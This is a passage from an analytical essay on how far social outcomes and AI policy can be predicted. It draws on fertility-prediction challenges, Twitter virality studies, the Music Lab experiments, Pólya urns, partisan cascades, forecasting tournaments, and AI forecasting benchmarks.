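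They are right that a low R² never proves that predictions have reached their limit. But their argument gives no reason to expect much improvement, because, as they acknowledge, the unknown share of variation due to chance could be large or small. It is also of little use to someone who has to decide now with existing data. Their claim that the limit cannot be measured may be too strong where scientists know how chance enters a process, since they can then estimate at least part of its effect.

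### Registers, language models and Dutch births

Yan and Rahal wrote that newer methods and unconventional data were beginning to allow highly accurate predictions of life outcomes. Some of the most ambitious work uses population registers, in which governments record everyone's jobs, addresses, benefits and family ties. Germans Savcisens and colleagues built a model called life2vec and trained it on Danish registers covering six million people. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) credit life2vec with showing that such sequences help to predict deaths and other outcomes.

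In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues split their data at random into training and test sets. This is a fair test of whether the model generalises to new people, but it is easier than forecasting, which requires applying patterns from past years to years that may be different.

Liu and colleagues tried something similar with much less data. They took a language model with 24 billion parameters, which had already learned from ordinary text how education, jobs and illnesses relate to one another, and trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given a life history cut off at a random point, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best older method. It predicted both the type and the person's age at the event correctly 35.3% of the time, against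 15.0%. So the older methods had missed information in the data, most of it about timing, as Yan and Rahal would expect. But some of these events are easy to predict (the next event after starting military service is almost always finishing it), whereas the Challenge involved predicting grades and evictions six years ahead.

A more direct test comes from the Netherlands. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) set out the plan for PreFer, a competition using a survey with many questions and registers covering the whole population. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, including Yan, Rahal and Salganik, report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026). The 147 participants used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All of them could use the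 survey data, and 12 teams worked with the registers on a national supercomputer.

Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Among people who had a child, recall is the share for whom the model predicted one. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" predictions that were correct. F1 is high only when both are high, and a perfect score is 1. The best register model had a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%, which gives an F1 of 0.59.

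| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 using only people's stated intentions | 0.64 | no such data |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

One team used a version of life2vec and another used a language model given people's life histories as text. Both had F1 scores of 0.57, slightly below the winner, which used decision trees, a long-established method. The best survey model outscored all three with a tiny fraction of the data. Part of its lead arose because births were more common in the survey data, which tends to raise F1. When Sivak and colleagues made births equally common in the two datasets, the survey model's score fell to 0.63. But the register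 data still gave no advantage, even when the two models made predictions about the same people.

Most of the predictive accuracy that the survey added came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only the answers to these questions scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey submissions beat it. When the researchers removed these answers and retrained two of the models, both performed substantially worse. The registers covered people's incomes, homes and relatives for up to 25 years, but did not record whether they intended to have children.

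More records would not have helped much, since the register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people, and the survey model improved little beyond about 1,000. Combining different teams' models did not help either, but combining register and survey data raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any forecaster could have reached. They simulated people who always act on their intentions, and assumed the forecaster knows each person's age, partner and intentions exactly. The forecaster still doesn't know how many months a couple will take to conceive, whether the pregnancy will lead to a birth, or whether contraception will fail. Medical research supplies estimates for the first two, but the effect of failed contraception is less certain. If it accounts for 1% of births, the highest possible F1 for the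 survey is about 0.94, and if it accounts for 17%, about 0.86.

This partly answers Yan and Rahal, since the estimate of chance does not depend on how well existing models perform. The best survey model's 0.76 is well below the ceiling, so better data and methods could improve predictions. Some of the gap may be due to chance in the rest of people's lives, though, because the simulated people never change their minds, split up or lose a job. Sivak and colleagues also acknowledge that some of what they treated as chance may be ignorance. Genes and the environment affect fertility, and a forecaster who could measure them might beat the ceiling.

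The method depends on knowing the mechanism. Doctors have studied thousands of couples and can say how likely conception is in a given month at a given age. Nobody has comparable figures for how likely a minister is to resign in a given month, or how often a leaked memo changes a company's plans. Without them, nobody can yet compute such a ceiling for the effects of an AI law.

### Skill and luck on Twitter

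Families in a survey mostly live separate lives. The fate of a law depends much more on people imitating one another, and in this respect it is closer to the spread of a post on social media. Martin and colleagues, whose distinction between skill and luck came up earlier, tested how well anyone could predict that spread before it began. They write the share of luck as

F = (average variance of success among cases of equal skill) / (variance of success among all cases) = 1 − R²,

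where R² is the ceiling, the score of a forecaster who knows everything about skill. In a world of pure skill F is 0, and in a world of pure luck it is 1.

The researchers collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how many retweets each would get. Fewer than 3% got ten or more. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week.

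The content of a tweet was almost useless for prediction. Its website, topic and even the past success of the same link gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's earlier tweets raised R² to 0.42. R² reached 0.48 on a subset of 183 million tweets for which every feature was available. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

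F for these tweets is therefore at most 0.52. Martin and colleagues think much of this remainder is luck, because adding more features had stopped helping. The attempt to predict Dutch births shows why this inference is risky. Teams with very different methods also reached similar scores on the registers, and more records hardly helped, but people's stated intentions contained information that the registers lacked. A researcher with only the registers could have mistaken the limit of the data for the limit of what can be predicted. Similarly, Martin and colleagues knew the topic of a page linked in a tweet but had no measure of how funny or moving it was.

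Their other approach is a simulation, which avoids this problem because the researchers decide what there is to know. They built an artificial network of 7 million users, in which a few have enormous followings, as on Twitter. One user posts something, each follower shares it with a fixed probability, and the followers of those who share it do the same, until nobody new shares it. A post's quality is its reproduction number, the average number of further people each sharer spreads it to. Martin and colleagues ran this process 1,000 times for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of quality, or 8 billion times. The runs for each combination start identically, so any differences between them are due only to luck.

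Under the conditions most like Twitter's, the highest possible R² was about 0.93 when all posts were equally good and the forecaster knew their quality and who had posted them. It was this high because users with many followers predictably reach more people. When quality varied across posts by 15% around an average of 0.2, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's quality exactly.

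Surprisingly, predictions get worse when posts differ in a way the forecaster can see. Martin and colleagues suggest this happens because the success of better posts is both larger and more erratic. A simple model shows why. If each person who shares a post passes it on to r others on average, the expected total number of sharers is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r). This is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If the number of people each sharer reaches follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), the standard deviation of the total rises from 2 to 30. A few highly contagious posts therefore add a lot of variation that nobody can predict.

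Nobody knows the quality of a post exactly. Martin and colleagues went back to posts of equal quality, with a reproduction number of 0.3, and gave the forecaster only a noisy estimate of that quality. The highest possible R² was 0.8 when the typical error was 20% of the true value, and below 0.6 when the error was 30%. They conclude that realistic limits are probably close to the R² of 0.48 they achieved with real tweets.

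That conclusion depends on how closely the artificial network resembles Twitter. The simulated users have no interests, so a post about football spreads as easily among chess players as among football fans. A forecaster who knew people's interests might therefore do better on the real site than the simulation suggests. Martin and colleagues accept that a more realistic model could give different figures. Few researchers can check such a model by rerunning a real social process from the same starting conditions, as the Music Lab experiment did with songs.

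The sensitivity to small errors probably applies more widely, because it comes from the arithmetic of copying. Suppose each country that passes an AI law prompts an average of 0.8 others to pass it too. On average, five countries will end up with the law, including the first. If each prompts 0.9 others instead, the average total is ten. An analyst would need an extremely good understanding of diplomacy to tell 0.8 from 0.9 in advance.

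### Predicting people and predicting policies

All of these results concern state forecasts. The Dutch models predict who will have a child, but they were not designed to predict how many more children people would have if childcare were free. The best predictors are often things that no policy could usefully change. People who say they intend to have a child often have one, but a government could not raise the birth rate by persuading people to change their survey answers. Similarly, a user's past success predicts retweets, but knowing this doesn't help anyone write a better tweet.

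A low R² is also compatible with precise knowledge of a policy's average effect. Suppose a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.2 points on average, and grades otherwise vary between children with a standard deviation of 0.6. If half of the children get tutoring, knowing which children got it explains less than 3% of the variation in grades, which is about as low as the R² for the median outcome in the study by Cantrell and colleagues. But a trial with 1,000 children in each group would estimate the average effect with a standard error of about 0.03, so the researchers could be confident that tutoring works, even though they could not say what grades any particular child would get.

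Lundberg and colleagues likewise observe that researchers can estimate group averages well even if the people within each group differ widely. They advise officials to worry less about the accuracy of predictions and more about whether the predictions lead to decisions that improve people's lives.

This is encouraging for policies that affect many separate people, but an AI law usually applies to a whole country at once. In the earlier example, a licensing law prevented five incidents a year on average, and luck moved each country's yearly count up or down by about 10. With one year of data from four similar countries that have the law and four that do not, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 7, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 1 would require 400 countries, 200 in each group, but only about 200 exist.

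## Experiments that run the same social process many times

Researchers cannot compare identical copies of a country with and without an AI law, but they can run a small social process many times from the same starting point, with different people in each run, and compare the results. They call each run a world. If a song becomes a hit in one world and fails in another, a forecaster who knew only the songs, the rules and the kind of people taking part would have had the same information about both worlds, and so could not have predicted both results correctly.

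This makes parallel worlds the most direct test of irreducible uncertainty. The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge could have come from poor data and models or from luck, but experiments with parallel worlds measure luck without any model. Suppose a song gets 2% of all downloads in four worlds and 6% in four others. The best single forecast is 4%, which is off by two percentage points in every world.

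The result still depends on what the forecaster knows. People are assigned to worlds at random, so a forecaster who knew everyone's tastes and order of arrival might do better. But nobody has such information about the future of AI policy.

### Music Lab

Matthew Salganik, who later led the Fragile Families Challenge, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, Music Lab, with two colleagues. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them for free. The bands were so obscure that neither a student radio DJ nor the music editor of a teenage website recognised any of them.

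The researchers ran two experiments in a row, each with about 7,000 people. In each, the site sent about 1,400 people to an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It sent about 700 to each of eight influence worlds, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the influence worlds showed a single list with the most downloaded song at the top.

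A song's share of downloads in the independent world measures its appeal to people who can't see each other's choices. Salganik and colleagues call this the song's quality, although it may have little to do with musical merit.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two songs' shares divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets nearly everything. To measure unpredictability, they took the gap between a song's shares in two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs of influence worlds and then over all songs:

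U = average over songs of the average of |share in world j − share in world k|.

For comparison, they split the independent world at random into two halves and measured the gap between those, repeating this 1,000 times.

*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports the Gini coefficients and listening rates. *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) reports the share that went to each world's most popular song. An equal split would have given each song 2.1%.

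| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (sorted list) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor to an influence world listened to its most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Gini coefficient, independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Top song's share, independent world | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Top song's share, influence worlds | 5.4% to 9.7% | 12.8% to 19.3% |

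In both experiments, a song's success varied more between influence worlds than between halves of the independent world. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the grid. The evidence for that increase is weaker, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the list had no effect.

Quality set only loose limits on success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts calculated how much it would help a music executive to know every song's appeal in advance. In the second experiment, an executive who predicted equal shares for all songs would have made errors totaling 0.77, where the worst possible total is 2. Using the shares from the independent world would have cut the total by 16%, to 0.65. Some of the remaining error was also predictable,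 because influence widens the lead of popular songs, and an executive who allowed for this would have done better.

Averages over many worlds were far more predictable than any single world. Songs' average ranks in the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ranks in the second. The sorted list's effect on inequality was also very consistent, as every influence world in the second experiment was more unequal than every one in the first. (The participants also differed between the experiments, with 36% female in the first and 74% in the second, but Salganik and Watts doubt that this mattered much.) The effect forecast was therefore much easier than the state forecast, since the website's owner could have learned how sorting the list affects inequality and still had little idea which song would win.

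### A different audience

Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international, using only two influence worlds and one independent world. Success in the influence worlds was about as unequal as before, but different songs did well. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery", which had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, came fifth in one influence world and sixth in the other.

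Success with one audience was almost useless for predicting success with the other. Using the shares from a world in the new experiment to predict those in a world from the second experiment would have reduced the error by only 2%, compared with predicting equal shares. Predicting in the opposite direction would have increased the error by 3%. Salganik and Watts consider these figures merely suggestive, but a simple explanation is that each world is a single noisy result and the two audiences had different tastes. An analyst who sees one country adopt an AI law has the same difficulty in predicting what another country will do.

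### Early luck in an urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple model of cumulative advantage. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Neither colour is better, but each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Zero, one and two reds are therefore equally likely, and the same pattern holds for any number of draws. After 100 draws, every total from 0 to 100 reds is equally likely. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before the first draw, even someone who knows everything about the urn can do no better than forecast a share of 0.5, which has an R² of 0.

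If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the urn holds 9 red balls and 3 blue ones. The final share of red then has an expected value of 9/12, or 0.75, and a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 13), or about 0.12, down from 0.29 at the start. Red has about a 97% chance of ending up with the majority. Averaged over all possible sequences of early draws, a forecast made after n draws has an R² of n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 after ten draws. The early draws are luck and reveal nothing about the merits of red, but they improve the forecast because they change the odds of every later draw.

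Ormerod and Glass found that Music Lab was also much easier to predict once it was under way. They looked at each world when a few songs began to pull ahead, which they defined as the point where the average number of downloads per song first exceeded the median by 10%. In the eight worlds with a sorted list, this happened after about 4% to 6% of all downloads. In four of them, a single song led at that point, with 7 to 13 downloads, and went on to win. In two others, the eventual winner was among three or four songs tied for the lead. Picking a song at random would be right one time in 48. In the ten worlds without a sorted list, no song that led alone at that point went on to win.

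An early leader may also win because it is the better song, and this method can't separate the two explanations.

### Whether better options recover

In the urn, the chance that the next ball is red always equals red's current share, so a lead doesn't tend to shrink. But people also have their own opinions. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that a worse option can keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if they decided alone, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of the next group will choose A. This lowers A's total share, so later groups feel less pressure to choose it, and its share keeps falling towards 15%.

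Van de Rijt found signs of such a correction in Music Lab. He split each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's song ranking with the ranking in the independent world. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second. Downloads by people who saw no counts would have given 0.79 and 0.75, so the correction was nearly complete in the first experiment but not in the second.

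Salganik and Watts had already tested how well good songs recover, in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). Partway through the experiment, they reversed the download counts in two worlds, so that the leading song swapped counts with the song in last place, the second with the 47th, and so on. People then downloaded the promoted songs more than the songs' quality would justify. In Van de Rijt's reanalysis, the better song regained ground in all 20 pairs where the false counts favoured the worse one. Among the later participants, the former leader beat the former last-placed song by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

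Those trials ended before the recovery was complete, so van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between two options, on subjects ranging from wallpaper to environmental proposals. False counts gave about 93% of earlier votes to the less popular option, which only 31% to 41% of people chose when they saw no counts. The more popular option regained the majority in all seven cases. But when participants could choose only from what two earlier participants had chosen, the less popular option kept its majority in two of the seven.

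Van de Rijt's results are about the final ranking of the options. He accepts that a song's level of success differed between worlds, which is what Salganik and colleagues had measured.

A correction can also be too slow to matter. In the example with option A, let w be the weight that people give to the crowd. The gap between A's share and 15% then shrinks as follows:

gap after n choices ≈ gap after m choices × (m/n)^(1 − w).

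The total number of choices must quadruple to halve the gap if w is 0.5, and must grow about a thousandfold if w is 0.9. Suppose 19 of the first 20 countries to regulate AI adopt a rule that only 15% of countries would adopt if they decided alone. By the time 200 countries have decided, about 40% of them will have the rule if w is 0.5, and about 79% if w is 0.9. In both cases the share would eventually fall to 15%, but only after more decisions than there are countries to make them.

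### Parties that swap sides

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used parallel worlds to study politics. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements, picking issues on which the parties did not yet have clear positions, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In two worlds, participants saw only the statements. In eight others, the colour of the text also showed which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far.

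Without this information, the parties' rates of agreement differed by about 10 percentage points on average. With it, the gap was 21 points among people with a weak attachment to their party and 29 among those with a strong one. But which party took which side was largely due to chance. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between any two influence worlds, the parties had swapped sides on an issue 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

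The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The party difference among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the party difference among everyone who answered later. Results from the worlds without influence predicted those in the influence worlds less well, but it is unclear how much less, because the paper gives the correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. A pollster inside one of the influence worlds would have found sharp party differences and could easily have attributed them to ideology.

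Macy and colleagues saw no sign that the worlds were correcting themselves. This may be due to their design, since participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much. A lead of one point therefore had the same influence as a lead of forty, and people who broke with their party did not weaken the signal unless they overturned the lead. The researchers chose this design because people can more easily know which party backs an issue than how strongly. That seems right for most voters, though politicians and lobbyists often see the actual numbers.

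In a second version, another 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Before predicting, those in the influence worlds also had to choose an explanation for the parties' positions. The researchers expected the game to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. Results in the influence worlds now correlated more strongly with those in the worlds without influence (0.69) than with the answers of the first ten people (0.42). The game may have made people think about the issue itself and pay less attention to what others had said.

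### Worlds of AI agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) repeated Music Lab with 168,480 AI agents run by 13 language models. An AI music generator wrote 48 new songs, and the agents received only the titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each model had one independent world, eight worlds that listed the songs in random order with the number of earlier recommendations for each, and eight that showed the same information but sorted the songs by that number.

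When the agents could not see earlier recommendations, the results hardly varied. With counts in random order, all 13 models produced less predictable outcomes than the people in Music Lab's first experiment. With sorted lists, outcomes were less predictable than people's for ten of the models and slightly more predictable for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AI worlds also lacked the steady correction that van de Rijt had found among people. With sorted lists, later recommendations were on average no closer to the agents' independent preferences than earlier ones.

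Agents running on more capable models copied each other less. A model's score on a general capability index had a correlation of about −0.7 with the unpredictability of its worlds relative to its independent world. Agents running on newer models will probably copy each other less on a task this simple, as Hashemi and colleagues also expect. The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs and the agents only read the words. All agents in a world ran on the same model, so groups that mix models may behave differently.

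How much luck affects the outcome depends on who takes part and how closely they look at the options. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents examine 12 songs instead of four, outcomes became more predictable. In the 2009 replication, the older audience listened to about twice as many songs as the younger one, and its outcomes also seemed more predictable. This comparison is weaker evidence because the audiences differed in many other ways.

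### From songs to AI policy

Music Lab's participants had little to lose by choosing the wrong free song, and they put little effort into the choice. The median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. Legislators have staff, hearings and much more at stake, so they may copy each other less. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and the media add to it, and the same could be true of politics.

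The songs were also fairly similar in appeal, and luck matters less when one option starts with a large advantage. If Pólya's urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, the final share of red averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. A proposal to ban all computers would fail in every world, but many disputes over AI policy are between options with similar support, where a few early endorsements could decide the result.

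Nobody in Music Lab lost anything when a song became popular, so nobody organised against it. But when an AI bill gains support, companies may lobby against it, and opponents may go to court or win the next election. If each draw from the urn adds a ball of the opposite colour, the share of red always approaches one half, whatever the early draws were. In the same way, opposition can make politics more predictable. But institutions can also protect an early winner, because many people have reasons to keep a law once it has created an agency and companies have paid to comply.

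Van de Rijt lists several conditions under which an inferior option can stay on top, and parts of AI policy seem to meet them. One is that an option becomes more valuable as more people use it. A technical standard for testing AI systems becomes more useful as more companies and regulators adopt it, whereas a song doesn't improve when others download it. Coalitions can also discourage members from leaving the majority by punishing those who do. If the first prominent supporters of an AI law happen to belong to one party, the other party may come to oppose it for that reason, as in the experiment by Macy and colleagues. Which framing of AI prevails may depend on early luck because the media repeat familiar descriptions. Someone who has only heard AI development described as a race is much like the participants who could choose only from what earlier people had chosen.

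Chance decided who arrived first in Music Lab, but the early movers in AI policy are often the United States, China, the European Union and a few large companies, which a forecaster can study beforehand. They may also hurry or wait because they know that others may follow them. Some of what looks like luck in the experiments would therefore be predictable in politics. But a decision by one large government has far more influence than one download, so an accident that changes that decision is less likely to average out.

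These experiments measured which options became popular, not the effects of the winning options. A forecaster may be unable to predict which of two incident-reporting standards will prevail but still be fairly sure that companies will report more incidents under either one than under no standard.

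## Forecasting tournaments and what improvement in them shows

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probabilities of the same events, such as whether a government will fall before June, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. If training, selection, pooling forecasts or a better model lowers the error on a set of questions, the error removed was due to ignorance. Suppose experts average a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.20 on several hundred questions, and a trained group reading the same newspapers averages 0.15. If the gap is too large to be luck, about 0.05 of the experts' error was avoidable, and at most about 0.15 was irreducible for someone with only those newspapers.

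If scores stop improving, that doesn't show that better forecasts are impossible. Forecasters may all be missing the same fact or idea, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge may have been.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later collected more than 82,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported finding no field in which they clearly beat simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Anyone could have applied those rules at the time, so wherever the rules did better, some of the experts' error was avoidable. Experts who combined many ideas did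 better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

The research agency of the American intelligence services then funded a tournament between university teams, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Its combined forecasts beat the official control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later, compared with the 2% or so expected if their success had been luck.

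*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a randomised trial, training in probabilistic reasoning improved ordinary people's accuracy too, by 6% to 12%. Ordinary forecasters working in teams beat the average of people working alone by about 10%.

The project is better known for a less certain result, that it reportedly outperformed a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concede that imprecise wording on its website has added to confusion about this comparison. The project and the market also combined individual forecasts differently, so the gap doesn't measure forecasters' skill alone.

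### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament's data to work out where such gains come from. In their model, an event happens if a hidden quantity is above a threshold, and each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that quantity. Bias is a consistent shift in the reading, information is how closely the reading follows the hidden quantity, and noise is variation in the reading that is unrelated to the hidden quantity.

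The difference matters because removing bias and noise helps only up to a point. Suppose that, on the public record, each of a hundred bills has a 60% chance of passing. The best possible forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. An analyst's forecasts average 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points that depends on mood and on the last article the analyst read. The expected score is then

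0.24 + 0.1² (bias) + 0.2² (noise) = 0.29,

which is worse than saying 50% every time. Getting rid of the noise brings the score to 0.25, and getting rid of the bias brings it to 0.24, where it stops. To do better, the analyst has to learn something new. If a look at the committees shows that half of the bills really have a 90% chance and the other half 30%, the best possible score falls to 0.15.

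Satopää and colleagues attributed about half of the superforecasters' advantage to less noise, and the rest about equally to less bias and more information. Much of the advantage therefore came from consistency, which can't improve once noise reaches zero. This gives some support to people who expect progress to run out. But the model behind these estimates can't show how close anyone is to the limit of accuracy, because it assumes that a hidden quantity fully determines each outcome, and therefore that perfect forecasts are possible.

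### Further ahead

Most of the questions in the intelligence tournament had answers within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. Some things stay predictable for longer. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage.

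For AI, the most useful longer test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* discusses the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

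The tournament was meant partly to show whose views about catastrophe deserve more trust, but so far it hasn't. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100.

### Underestimating AI

Both groups did badly on AI. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
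|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, although both groups had access to the same public information. This suggests that some of the superforecasters' error was due to ignorance. The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the true figure may be closer to 3 to 1.

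The AI experts' forecasts may also have been more accurate because the experts were optimistic about technology in general, rather than because they were well informed about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Climate experts also expected almost twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were more than thirty times too high. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

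Bad luck should sometimes make forecasts too high, so repeated errors in the same direction suggest ignorance. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU had already proved far too low by 2022. Forecasters underestimated progress again in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the stature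 of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd's own forecasts were among the better ones, and his account of what went wrong is more informative than the scores. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the error. First, he had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when a steady trend would have doubled the score again, to 20%. This was a conceptual mistake that he could have avoided at the time. Second, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put his forecast about halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. That was a sensible response to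 real uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. Todd writes that he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Other forecasters had already done better on the same benchmark with less information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the median forecast in an early 2025 survey was 40% for FrontierMath at the end of that year. The result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

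The misses are hard to blame on chance, because forecasters made the same mistake several times and at least one cause was an error in reasoning. But this doesn't show that the people who predicted the fastest progress understood AI best. With enough forecasters, someone will have predicted almost any outcome, and company leaders could also see unreleased models that others couldn't.

### AI as a forecaster

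Until recently, the most accurate forecasters were teams of people. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute set up ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on a constantly renewed set of questions and compares them with superforecasters. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction markets and similar platforms. In an earlier update, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). As late as February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

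Five months later, in July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, runs its own searches and combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had answered their questions once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, although much of their strength comes from working in teams and revising their forecasts. Hatch, of Good Judgment, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute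 acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

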